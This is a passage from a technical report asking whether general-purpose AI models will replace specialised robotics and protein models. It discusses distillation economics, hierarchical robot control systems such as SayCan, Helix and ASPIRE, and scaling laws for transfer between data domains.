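Specialising saves money when N × s is greater than F, where F is the one-off cost of making the small model, s is the saving on each request, and N is the number of requests the model serves before it goes out of date. If F is $1 million and s is a tenth of a cent, the small model has to serve a billion requests to repay its cost. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each making one request a second for 16 hours a day, would make that many in about 17 days, but a laboratory with one such robot would need more than 47 years. Protein research can also involve many requests. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single swaps, so scoring all the swaps in about 175,000 such proteins would take a billion requests.

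Fast progress in general-purpose models weakens the case for specialising. A price cut reduces s, and a much better model reduces N because it makes the small model obsolete sooner. But a developer with a well-tested distillation process can repeat it for each new generation, which also reduces F.

The economics of a small model are much the same whoever makes it, and the owner of the large model has an advantage because distillation needs many of the large model's outputs, which the owner gets at cost. Chen Tianxing, the RoboDojo researcher, hopes that general-purpose companies will make their models smaller while robotics companies work on cheaper and better robots. The economic argument is therefore the best reason to expect many separate sets of weights, but most of the small models would be derived from a few general-purpose ones and would need them again for the next version, so it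 gives little reason to expect separate families of models.

### Data from one factory or one home

Tedrake would start from somebody else's base model, but he still sees an advantage for companies that deploy robots. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, relays his point that robotics companies on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce. Such data might include how a worn clamp holds a part, or how one supplier's packaging tears. In his interview with Automated, Tedrake describes a cycle in which more capable robots lead to wider deployment, which produces data that makes the next robots more capable. He also says that the field has yet to prove itself outside the laboratory.

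Tedrake has a commercial interest in this argument. He runs Walden Robotics, a spin-off from Toyota's research institute that launched with $300 million and a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. The company does have some factory experience. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, reports that its robots have worked full production shifts alongside people since May, loading machines, gathering parts into kits and assembling components. Adrien Gaidon, another cofounder, says that manufacturers keep changing their processes, and that a machine that cannot keep learning becomes a burden.

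A general-purpose model might learn some of a factory's procedures without any new training. Wenli Xiao, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the model did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt, 机器之心 reports. A factory could show Astra videos of its own procedures in the same way. But data from months of production shifts would probably not fit into a prompt, so a company would want to train a model on it.

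That training would produce separate weights, but it could start from a general-purpose model, as Tedrake recommends. General-purpose companies could also pay for access to factories. Walden's advantage would then depend on its contracts with manufacturers, who might be unwilling to let recordings leave the factory, or might license them to several companies. A robotics company with exclusive access would have a strong product, even if it built its model on another company's.

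*Position: Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extends the argument from factories to individual people. It defines a specialist by its close tie to one user and their surroundings, rather than by a narrow set of tasks. Its three cases are agents that automate a person's daily web activities, wearable assistants that predict what the wearer will do, and robots that help in the home. In all three, the most important data is the record of the system's interactions with the user, which exists only after deployment.

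Nobody can buy that record in advance, so this argument addresses the big laboratories' budget advantage better than a general complaint about scarce data does. But any company that deploys an assistant will collect that record, and OpenAI plans its own humanoid robot. Millions of personalised copies of one general-purpose model would count as specialists under the paper's definition, yet a company that makes robot models today would still have lost its business.

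Ding expects specialised robot models to survive mainly where they are tied to a particular industry. He points to medicine and law, where customers still want specialised models and services despite the progress of general-purpose ones. His comparison works better for services than for models. Many physicians use OpenEvidence, a specialised medical service, even though those in the NYU Langone study preferred general-purpose models' answers.

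## The case for a division of labour

The third view is that general-purpose models will direct specialised ones, check their work or build them, while specialised models keep doing whatever has to be fast or precise. The takeover and persistence views instead treat the two kinds of model as competing for the same work.

Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services is an early theory of this kind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. He preferred to look at the research and development that produces AI systems and at the tasks those systems perform. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can take it over piece by piece. Eventually people would be able to get a new AI service for almost any task, an arrangement Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services. "Automated service development is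 general intelligence," he wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop. No single service has to be general, because the generality comes from the ability to develop new services.

The case for a division of labour is strongest if tasks are fairly separate. Drexler expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, traffic planning and ancient Greek. If he was right, one model that learns all three has little advantage over three models that each learn one.

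Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* for the forum LessWrong. He argued that, as deep learning had shown, a system that learns a whole task does better than one that engineers assemble from parts. He thought this had already happened in computer vision and language and was starting to happen in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computation, but doubted that they would stay ahead. Richard Ngo objected in *Comments on CAIS* that the weaker each service is, the harder it is to combine services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

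Events since 2019 support about half of Drexler's theory. One model now translates, programs and answers chemistry questions, which counts against his idea of a separate service for each task. But these models also write software and train other models, which is the automated development he described.

### A slow model above a fast one

In robotics, Google's SayCan divided the work in 2022 between a language model and a set of ready-made skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". It chose every step in the same way:

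1. The language model estimated how likely each description was to be the next line of a plan for the user's request.
2. A second model, trained on robot experience, used the camera image to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed at that moment.
3. The system multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.
4. It added that step to the plan and began again, until the best next line was "done".

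Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.2. If no sponge is in reach, the second model might give them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each skill's two scores gives 0.06 for the sponge and 0.18 for the counter, so the robot goes to the counter. In Google's tests, SayCan chose a correct sequence of steps for 84% of requests and carried it out for 74%.

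SayCan's language model could not see the room and could only pick from the list. Physical Intelligence removed both limits in Hi Robot, a system from early 2025. Its upper model takes in camera images and the user's words, and writes a short command in ordinary English, such as "pick up one slice of bread". A VLA turns the command into arm movements. The upper model writes a new command about once a second, or as soon as the user speaks, so a person can correct the robot while it works by saying "that's not trash". Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned both models for robots. The system followed instructions better than a version with GPT-4o as the upper model, so at that time a specialised model was the better choice even for writing the commands.

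Figure's Helix, from the same month, passes a list of numbers between its layers instead of English. A vision-and-language model with 7 billion parameters produces the list, which summarises the scene and the request, seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with fresh camera images and sets the position of the humanoid's arms, hands, head and torso 200 times a second. If a new list is late, the small network keeps using the previous one. Figure trained the two together, so an error in the movement led to corrections in both.

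Designers split the work mainly because large models are slow. Williams reports that the biggest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Today's general-purpose models are even slower. *HITCH* (2026) describes a humanoid robot controlled by a model that takes seconds per turn and can't observe the scene again until each command finishes. A VLA can reach roughly towards a cup and correct its aim on the way, but this model needs the cup's position before the robot moves. The harness, the software around the model, therefore includes tools for measuring positions. In *ATLAS* (2026), another humanoid system, the fast controller runs on the robot, while the vision-and-language work runs through an outside computer, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent.

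The boundary between the layers has also moved down. Xu Huazhe, who founded a robotics company and teaches at Tsinghua University, told a podcast that when someone asked for tomatoes and eggs, a large model used to plan steps such as opening the fridge, and a robot model carried them out. Astra can give instructions as detailed as "move your hand two centimetres to the right". Xu thinks this turns the layer underneath into something like a set of reflexes (虎嗅网 quotes the interview).

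### Directing compared with checking

The rise from 5.83% to 25.83% when Astra checked a VLA's movements comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by the Chinese company SenseTime and its partners. The lower figure is the pair's success rate when Astra set subgoals and left all the movement to the VLA, not the VLA's success rate on its own. The VLA was π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that the team had fine-tuned for the RoboDojo benchmark.

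| Arrangement on RoboDojo | Success rate | Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 moves | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 |
| Astra checks each movement | 23.61% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four movements at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.6 |
| Astra checks movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.3 |

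When Astra directed π0.5 in the style of SayCan, by giving it subgoals, π0.5 did no better than without them, so it probably struggled with the movements rather than the plan. Checking helped because Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it. When Astra checked four movements at a time, it used about as many tokens as when it worked alone, and its success rate was ten percentage points higher.

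The demonstrations in the last two rows came from the benchmark's training set. Astra studied them beforehand and wrote notes and helper programs, with no change to its weights. Studying alone took it slightly past the best result from checking without demonstrations. But checking and studying together did far better than either alone, so π0.5 was still contributing something that Astra had not learned from the same kind of data.

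The robot company Galbot tested a similar pairing in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On RoboDojo, π0.5 proposed 50 small movements at a time. Astra either let the robot carry out up to the first 15 or substituted one to five of its own. All four tests in the table ran in simulation.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
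| RoboDojo, 10 two-armed tasks | 15.67% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboCasa365, 15 household tasks | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| RoboLab, 10 one-armed tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| 10 tasks with many-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the pair's movements came straight from π0.5, and the rest were Astra's corrections. The pair's lead over π0.5 is somewhat overstated, because Galbot deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly, and took that model's score from published results instead of running it again. The comparison with Astra alone is more reliable, since both started from the same scenes. The pair scored 100 to Astra's 40 at folding clothes, but 38 to Astra's 60 at sorting objects by a spoken-style instruction.

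The pair's overall lead over Astra alone on RoboCasa365 could easily be chance. The pair succeeded from 13 starting positions where Astra alone failed, and Astra alone succeeded from nine where the pair failed. The breakdown by type of task is more informative. On single tasks that π0.5 had trained on, the pair and π0.5 both succeeded 52% of the time, and Astra alone succeeded 28% of the time. On combinations of tasks that were new to π0.5, Astra alone reached 56%, the pair 36% and π0.5 4%. A specialised partner seems to improve results on tasks its training covers and worsen them on others. Astra's supervision also did harm when the tasks were setting up a coffee mug and washing lettuce. π0.5 alone completed five of ten attempts, and neither arrangement with Astra completed any.

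In Galbot's tests, Astra used fewer tokens when it supervised a specialised model than when it controlled the robot alone. Fifty RoboDojo runs took 625 million tokens with π0.5's help and 1.13 billion without it. SenseTime's tests found no such saving. Supervision is expensive in either case, and a factory would pay for it again with every part it handled. 虎嗅网 reports that a single run under Astra's supervision cost $17.72 in Nvidia's tests.

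### General-purpose models as builders

A general-purpose model that builds something for a robot does most of its compute-intensive reasoning once. Lu, Wu and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities took this approach in *ASPIRE* (2026), in which a coding agent writes ordinary Python programs for a robot. The programs call a fixed set of functions for recognising objects, planning paths and moving the arm. The system records every call's inputs and outputs, with images from before and after, so the agent can identify which part failed.

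In one simulated task, the robot found a radio on a table but never reached it. The records showed that recognition had worked but the path planner kept returning errors. The agent worked out that the robot's planned standing position was about 20 centimetres from the table edge, inside the zone the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. It rewrote the program to try approaching from other angles, and the robot picked up the radio. A second agent independently tests any such repair before it goes into a shared library, where agents working on later tasks can find it. When repairs to one program stop helping, ASPIRE generates several different programs, runs them all and develops the best.

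With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE averaged 72% on three groups of tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark that moves the objects or changes the instructions. π0.5 did far worse and largely failed when the wording changed. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE reached 99% across all 80 tasks. The agent practised on 15 layouts of each task, and Lu and colleagues then ran one finished program on 50 new layouts. With the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, ASPIRE reached 98.8% on one group, and writing and debugging cost about $12 a task. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that a later system, RAX, beat ASPIRE's Opus 4.6 results by 48.8 points on long tasks with moved objects, with little or no practice on the altered layouts.

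Some of this carried over to real hardware. An agent using GPT-5.5 had to write a program to lift a soda can with a robot whose arms and functions differed from those of the simulated one. Its program worked in 19 of 20 trials when the agent was given a skill from the simulation library, and in 13 when it wasn't. The agent also used about a tenth of the tokens when it had the skill. On a drawer task, the program worked in 11 of 20 trials with a skill and in none without one.

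ASPIRE fits Drexler's picture of automated development, but it is awkward for anyone who sells VLAs, because the general-purpose model builds a program without using a VLA. The remaining specialised work is in the functions that people supply, which limit what the agent can make the robot do. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that Jim Fan, who leads Nvidia's robotics research, calls the pattern a "Physical Bitter Lesson". His team put Astra into ASPIRE on the day of its release, and the scores jumped overnight without major changes to the system.

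In Xiao, Xie and colleagues' *ENPIRE* (2026), the agents can also train neural networks, so the product may be a conventional specialised robot policy. Using a few minutes of example recordings and some human feedback, the agents first write software that resets the scene and checks whether an attempt succeeded. They then work without people, choosing a training method, testing the resulting policy on the robot, reading the logs and changing the code. With eight robots sharing results, the time to reach a near-perfect policy for pushing pins into four-millimetre holes fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, though token use grew faster than the time saved.

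The best ENPIRE policies succeeded 99% of the time, but a run counted as a success if the robot managed the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that worked on only about 40% of them would score 99%. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes, but a production line might not have time for the retries. Real hardware was also much harder than simulation. All three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed with the real block. ENPIRE's agents also used an existing VLA, Nvidia's GR00T. They had planning software position the gripper above an object before GR00T took over, which raised GR00T's success rate in simulation.

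Humanoid robots often have three layers: a general model for reasoning, a VLA for choosing movements, and a controller that coordinates the whole body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the VLA and connects Astra directly to a library of skills for walking to a place, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers. The robot first explores the kitchen, and Astra builds a simulated copy of the room from the robot's recordings. When someone asks for their medicine, Astra uses saved images to work out which drawer it is in, then calls the skills one after another. The system needed no training data from that kitchen and no new policy.

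HomeBody has the same structure as SayCan, with a far better model on top. It suggests that a robot can do without a learned middle layer when the job is slow and the robot's skills cover it. But Huh and colleagues demonstrate it on two kitchen tasks, too few to tell whether it would beat a good VLA, and part of their footage is sped up 4 to 14 times.

### Whether the division will last

Shah predicted that structured systems would come first and lose their lead later. Several of these results fit that prediction. Setting subgoals for a VLA, the standard arrangement a few years ago, now works less well than letting Astra do everything. Astra alone beat the pair on unfamiliar combinations of household tasks. When the SenseTime team gave Astra demonstrations and up to ten times the normal number of steps, it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo with no VLA, compared with 54.17% for the pair. 虎嗅网 also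 reports the argument that nobody has yet optimised models like Astra for physical work, so enough data about contact could remove their present weaknesses. Zhu Zheng, a cofounder of the robot-model company GigaAI, gives firms like his "one to two years".

Astra's 81.9% success rate is weaker evidence about real robots than it seems. Most of it came from the extra steps, which roughly tripled the success rate, and an average run took more than three hours. A simulated robot can fail repeatedly without harm, but a real one may spill the drink or damage its own hand. When the same team moved to real robots, they concluded that they could no longer raise the success rate by allowing more time.

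More data would not make a large model fast, so a division between slow and fast computation will probably last as long as the most capable models are large. But Figure trained both the slow and fast parts of Helix, and OpenAI could do the same for Astra, so this division would not necessarily keep today's makers of robot policies in business.

Of the three roles, directing by subgoals already looks outdated. Checking is worthwhile as long as VLAs make some movements better than general-purpose models, as they still do with many-fingered hands. Building has the best prospects, because stronger general-purpose models build better programs and policies, which can then run on little compute. Biology has a similar division of labour, in which an agent calls a protein model as a tool, but the reason for it is knowledge more than speed.

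### Four points that separate the views

Whether general-purpose models take over, specialised models persist, or the two divide the work depends first on transfer between fields. If learning about text, code and images makes a model better at moving a robot or judging a protein, and joint training does not harm its performance, then one large model has an advantage that no specialist can match. If the fields are as loosely connected as Drexler supposed, combining them gains little.

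Whether robots will still need specialised models depends partly on how precisely a general-purpose model can control them directly. If it could guide the last few millimetres of an insertion by itself, it would need only ordinary control software underneath. In biology, the question is partly whether a general-purpose model can learn what a protein language model learns from millions of sequences, or will have to keep querying one.

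Fourth, to absorb specialised models, general-purpose AI companies must obtain physical and biological data that others now hold. Their models must also answer each request quickly and cheaply enough for a robot or a laboratory to use.

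## How learning in one domain carries over to another

When a model learns from several fields, data from one may improve or worsen its performance in another. Researchers call this effect transfer, which is positive when the data helps and negative when it harms.

### Why other data can help or harm

Joint training, in which one model learns from several fields' data, can help when the fields share structure. A model that predicts the next frame of a video has to represent where objects are and how they move, and a robot policy needs the same information. More varied data also helps keep a model from learning coincidences. If the cup in every robot demonstration stands on a blue table, the model can learn from pictures of cups elsewhere that the table doesn't matter. Some reasoning, such as counting or following a sequence of steps, is useful in almost any field.

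Stulp and colleagues distinguish several levels in robots, from language at the top to motor skills at the bottom. Transfer can succeed at one level and fail at another, so a robot might learn from text what a corkscrew is for and still be unable to turn one.

Training on one field can make a model worse at another, because parameter changes that reduce the error on one batch of examples may increase the error on the other field. For example, two robot arms with different joints need different commands for the same camera image, so their data conflicts until the model learns to tell the arms apart. The model's capacity is also limited, so parameters that store facts about one field may be unavailable for another.

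In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) reported signs of this competition during training. When a model with 2.7 billion parameters learned from speech and text together, its error on speech stopped falling for roughly 15,000 training steps. Such pauses were rarer in larger models, as one would expect if the smaller ones lacked capacity.

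In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that adding captioned images to a model's training made it worse at predicting ordinary text, but adding raw video did not. They suspect the harm came from the captions, whose wording differs from that of ordinary text, rather than from the images.

### How much target data pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and trained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. That extra amount followed a simple formula:

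T = k × D^α × N^β

T is the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much as pretraining did, and D is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters (N) and 1 million characters of Python (D), D^α is about 12 and N^β is about 1,100, so T is 19,000 × 12 × 1,100, or about 250 million characters. Pretraining on text therefore helped as much as an extra 250 million characters of Python would have, about 250 times what the model had.

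| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining was worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 250 million | 250 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 600 million | 600 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 380 million | 38 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 910 million | 91 |

Making a model ten times larger multiplies the benefit of pretraining by about 2.4. Using ten times as much Python data increases that benefit by half, so it becomes much smaller relative to the data the model already has. Because the exponent for model size (β) is about twice the exponent for Python data (α), making the model ten times larger increases the benefit of pretraining about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python.

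The formula holds only when target data is scarce. When Python was plentiful, pretraining hurt performance. Small models pretrained on text never caught up with same-sized models trained only on Python, even when given 10 or 100 times the Python those models needed to approach their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained parameters seem to become too fixed to adapt to the new data. They add that large models might behave differently and that better tuning might fix the problem.

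"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also tested pretraining on an equal mix of text and programming languages other than Python. Compared with text alone, the mix raised k, the constant in the paper's formula for how much Python data pretraining replaces, to 210,000 and lowered α, the exponent on the amount of fine-tuning data, to 0.096. The mix was therefore worth more than text alone when there was very little Python to fine-tune on, but only by about tenfold. The paper describes this small gain as surprising, since the mix contained 240 billion characters of code. It concludes that data from the target field is far more valuable than data from neighbouring fields.

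By this formula, pretraining should help a lot with robot control, where data is scarce, and less with protein sequences, which are plentiful. However, Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python, which contains English in its comments and function names. Nothing similar connects text to grip force or amino acids, so the formula's constants could be much less favourable for motion or molecules.

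*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the transfer gap to measure the most that pretraining could contribute with unlimited pretraining data. If text can teach a model only a small part of robot control, developers will have to collect robot data to teach the rest, however much text they have.

### When two kinds of data stop competing

Hernandez and colleagues trained on one kind of data after another. For training on two kinds at once, Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted a formula that includes competition between them. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules written as strings of symbols. For an equal mix of two kinds, the formula is:

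joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. The separate losses come from two models of the same size as the joint one, each trained on one kind of data. C is the synergy, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms, A/N^a and B/D^b, represent the competition between the two kinds. A/N^a shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and B/D^b shrinks as the total number of training tokens D grows. Each pair of kinds has its own values of C, A, B, a and b.

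Synergy outweighs competition when C is greater than the sum of the competition terms, A/N^a + B/D^b. For example, if C is 0.10 and the competition terms add up to 0.15 in a small model, the joint model's loss is 0.05 higher than the average loss of the separate models. If a larger model and more data reduce the competition terms to 0.06, the joint model's loss is 0.04 lower than the separate models' average.

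For speech and text, the crossing point that needed the least compute was, by the formula, at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. It passed the demanding test of doing better than both a speech model and a text model of the same size.

The formula makes such an outcome likely, though, because C stays the same at every size while both competition terms shrink towards zero. Any pair with a positive C must therefore reach synergy eventually. Speech and text are also two forms of the same language. One successful prediction about them is therefore weak evidence of whether text and robot movements would reach synergy at an affordable size.

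### Newer formulas for mixed data

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, reached a less encouraging result from 268 training runs on text, images and audio. Their models had up to 8.3 billion parameters and used only a few of their internal blocks, known as experts, for each token. The formula adjusts both the size of the model and the amount of data:

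- effective size = N × e^(c × (1 − h))
- effective data = D × e^(v × g)

Here D is the amount of target data, h is its share of the mix, and g is the share of another kind of data. A negative c means the target loses capacity to the rest of the mix. A negative v means the other kind of data interferes with learning the target, and a positive v means it helps.

Text and images interfered with each other, with v at about −0.56 in one direction and −0.58 in the other. In a mix of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images would cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or 5% of the text. Images interfered more with audio, at −0.80, while audio had no reliable effect on text or images.

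The loss of capacity was larger. When a kind of data makes up a tenth of the training data, the model performs on it as though it had only 66% of its parameters if the data is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio. Robot movements would probably also be a small share of a general-purpose model's training data. If they behaved like audio, the model would need to be about five times as large to learn them equally well.

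The figure for images combines two opposite effects. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated them, text helped the model understand images (+0.40) but interfered with generating them (−0.72). A robot policy has to interpret images and also produce movements, so text could plausibly help with interpreting the images but hinder producing the movements.

Khandelwal and colleagues checked the formula on three more runs, one with a larger model, and eight of nine predictions came within 2.6% of the measured loss. In one run, they continued training a text-only model on a mix with only 20% text, and its error on text jumped and did not settle. This didn't happen with 80% text. A company that adds robot data to a finished general-purpose model may therefore also have to keep training it on a lot of text.

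Tong and colleagues found much less interference. Their model trained on 520 billion text tokens and the same amount of video, and it predicted text as well as one trained on the text alone. The results may differ because the models shared their parameters differently. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate blocks in most of their comparisons. When a larger model instead learned how to allocate its 256 experts, most of them came to specialise in text. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 experts and saw no such specialisation. A joint model may avoid interference by becoming partly a collection of specialised components.

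In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) criticise earlier formulas for including the amount of each kind of data but not how much of it is paired. In one experiment, they trained a small model on images and recordings of digits, and part of its task was to add a digit in an image to a digit in a recording. Extra unpaired images or recordings never improved its performance on addition, which stayed at chance until the model had at least 2,900 matched pairs and had gone through them often enough.

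For a robot, each matched pair would be a camera image and the movement the robot made at that moment. Ordinary web video contains no such pairs.

### Gato's 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato was the first big attempt to use one model for language, images, games and robots. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted words, patches of images, button presses, and the angles and forces of a robot's joints into tokens. They then trained one network to predict the next word or action, and kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot without delays.

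Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks. It could also write captions and hold a simple conversation. But it learned most of its control tasks by imitating recordings of specialised agents.

Reed and colleagues tested transfer by keeping four tasks out of training. They pretrained copies of a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on different datasets and then fine-tuned each copy on a few demonstrations of a new task.

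| New task | Pretraining on all data | Pretraining on images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best result | Harmed performance |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than data from the same 3D world | Helped |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

The last column is the most relevant to absorption, because general-purpose models learn mainly from text and images. Such data helped with one of the four tasks, the one whose scenes looked most like photographs. Reed and colleagues think performance on boxing suffered because the game's graphics look unlike anything else in the training data.

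After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time at a new task, stacking a blue block on a green one with a real robot arm. A model trained from scratch on that task succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato's earlier training included thousands of recordings of the same kind of arm stacking red blocks on blue ones, and its fine-tuning also used simulated examples of the new task. The result shows transfer between two stacking tasks, but provides no evidence that training on captions or conversation helped.

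Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's size on Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. The Atari-only network could use all its capacity and training for Atari, so the comparison doesn't show whether it did better because of the capacity or the training.

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test compares a joint model with a specialised one that has the same number of parameters, training computation and target data. It is hard to hold all three equal, because adding images to a text model's training increases the computation, and replacing some of the text with images reduces the target data. Researchers can run both comparisons, or they can train the specialised model on further passes over its own data until it has used the same computation as the joint model.

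Whether training on images appears to help a model learn text can depend on whether one counts only the computation spent on text or all of it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much computation a model needs to reach a given text loss when it also learns from images. With one image token for every ten text tokens, the model needed about 5% less computation on text but 4.7% more in total.

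The same problem affects their most striking finding, that models also trained on images were better at solving mazes and reading maps described entirely in words. This lead grew with model size. Both groups of models trained on the same amount of text, so the images gave one group 30% more training tokens. But adding images hardly changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks, so extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain in spatial reasoning.

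Tong and colleagues ran a fairer test, on answering questions about images. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of such questions, and others on 20 billion tokens of questions plus 80 billion of text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models did better, with a fifth of the question data. Similarly, a mix of navigation recordings and ordinary video beat the same total amount of navigation recordings alone at predicting what a moving robot's camera would see next. The specialists may have done worse because they had to reuse examples. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a third pass over the same images was worth only 23% as much as fresh data. In that case, joint training would still have a real advantage, but it would come from having more data and not necessarily from shared structure.

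When size and computation are equal, a specialised model can be more accurate on its own data than a model trained jointly on several datasets. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026) found this for each of its specialists, which predict the flow of air around cars and wings. As the number of datasets in joint training grew from two to six, the joint model's error on the first dataset rose from 0.151 to 0.174. Joint training was meant to improve predictions for new shapes, which is a different test.

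Comparing models trained on equal amounts of data doesn't settle whether learning carries over either. *CrossTrace* (2026) trained a model to propose scientific hypotheses using 1,180 examples, half of them from outside the target field. It did 99.3% as well as a model trained on 1,180 examples from the target field. The outside examples may have made up for the missing ones, or the 590 examples from the target field may have been enough by themselves. Ruling out the second explanation would take a third model trained only on those 590.

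Many reported gains in robotics are not clear evidence of transfer between tasks, because the models being compared had different starting points. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a successor to Gato that matched or beat some specialised systems at handling objects, playing games and operating software. Its developers built it on a large pretrained model, as Google did with RT-2, so its success may reflect the size or quality of that model as much as any transfer. Tong and colleagues trained from scratch to avoid this problem.

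Target data can also leak into pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues worried that their web text already contained some Python, so they added a known amount to check and found that most of the effect was real transfer. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that common tests of transfer between robots, including those that use the shared Open X-Embodiment data, involve robots that the model has already trained on, so they do not show how it would handle a new one.

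A company that has already paid to train a general-purpose model on text may reasonably ignore some of these conditions, because it mainly needs to know whether adding robot data to that model costs less than building a separate one. However, a fair test shows where an advantage comes from, so it is a better guide to whether the advantage will last.

### Does transfer grow with scale?

Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to transfer better. Their results gave some support, since larger versions of Gato learned new stacking tasks from fewer demonstrations. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes Gato as not yet fully benefiting from sharing one model across tasks, and reports the same hope for a larger version.

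Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), researchers added worked examples from one field to prompts for problems in another. The examples often made models with 3 to 7 billion parameters perform worse but consistently helped those with 12 to 32 billion. The transfer came through the prompt rather than through training, but the result suggests that larger models are better at recognising what two fields have in common.

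The conjecture can mean that the harm from joint training fades as models grow, or that it turns into a growing benefit. The airflow models support only the first meaning, because making the joint model larger or training it longer closed most of the performance gap with the specialists. The stronger claim, that no specialist could keep up, requires the benefit to keep growing even when the specialist is equally large.

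The formulas differ on whether competition between domains turns into synergy as models grow. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula, it does so at some size whenever C is positive. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a negative effect shrinks as the model and its data grow but never becomes positive. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses transfer values between 0 and 1, which rules out harm by assumption. Because each formula assumes part of the answer, settling the question requires experiments at larger sizes. Khandelwal and colleagues have not tested their formula on models that use well over 10 billion parameters per token, or on more than a trillion tokens.

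Several results would count against the conjecture. A specialist's lead over a joint model might stop shrinking as both grow, with target data and computation held equal. Large models might ossify, which would favour training from scratch wherever target data is plentiful, as it is for protein sequences. New general-purpose models might also keep improving at text and code but not at robot control.

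## Robot models trained on web data and on other robots' data

Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) expect what the base model learned from the web about cups and kitchens to help a robot arm that has little experience with them. Many also train on recordings from robots quite unlike the one they want to control. Several groups have tested how much each kind of data helps by leaving it out and measuring how much worse the robot performs.

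### From camera image to movement

A VLA controls a robot in a loop:

1. The robot sends the model its latest camera images and the instruction in words. Many robots also send the positions of their own joints.
2. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format that the model uses for words. The model can then process the picture and the instruction as one sequence.
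3. From that sequence, the model works out the next movement or the next few movements.
4. Simple control software drives the motors to the new position, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

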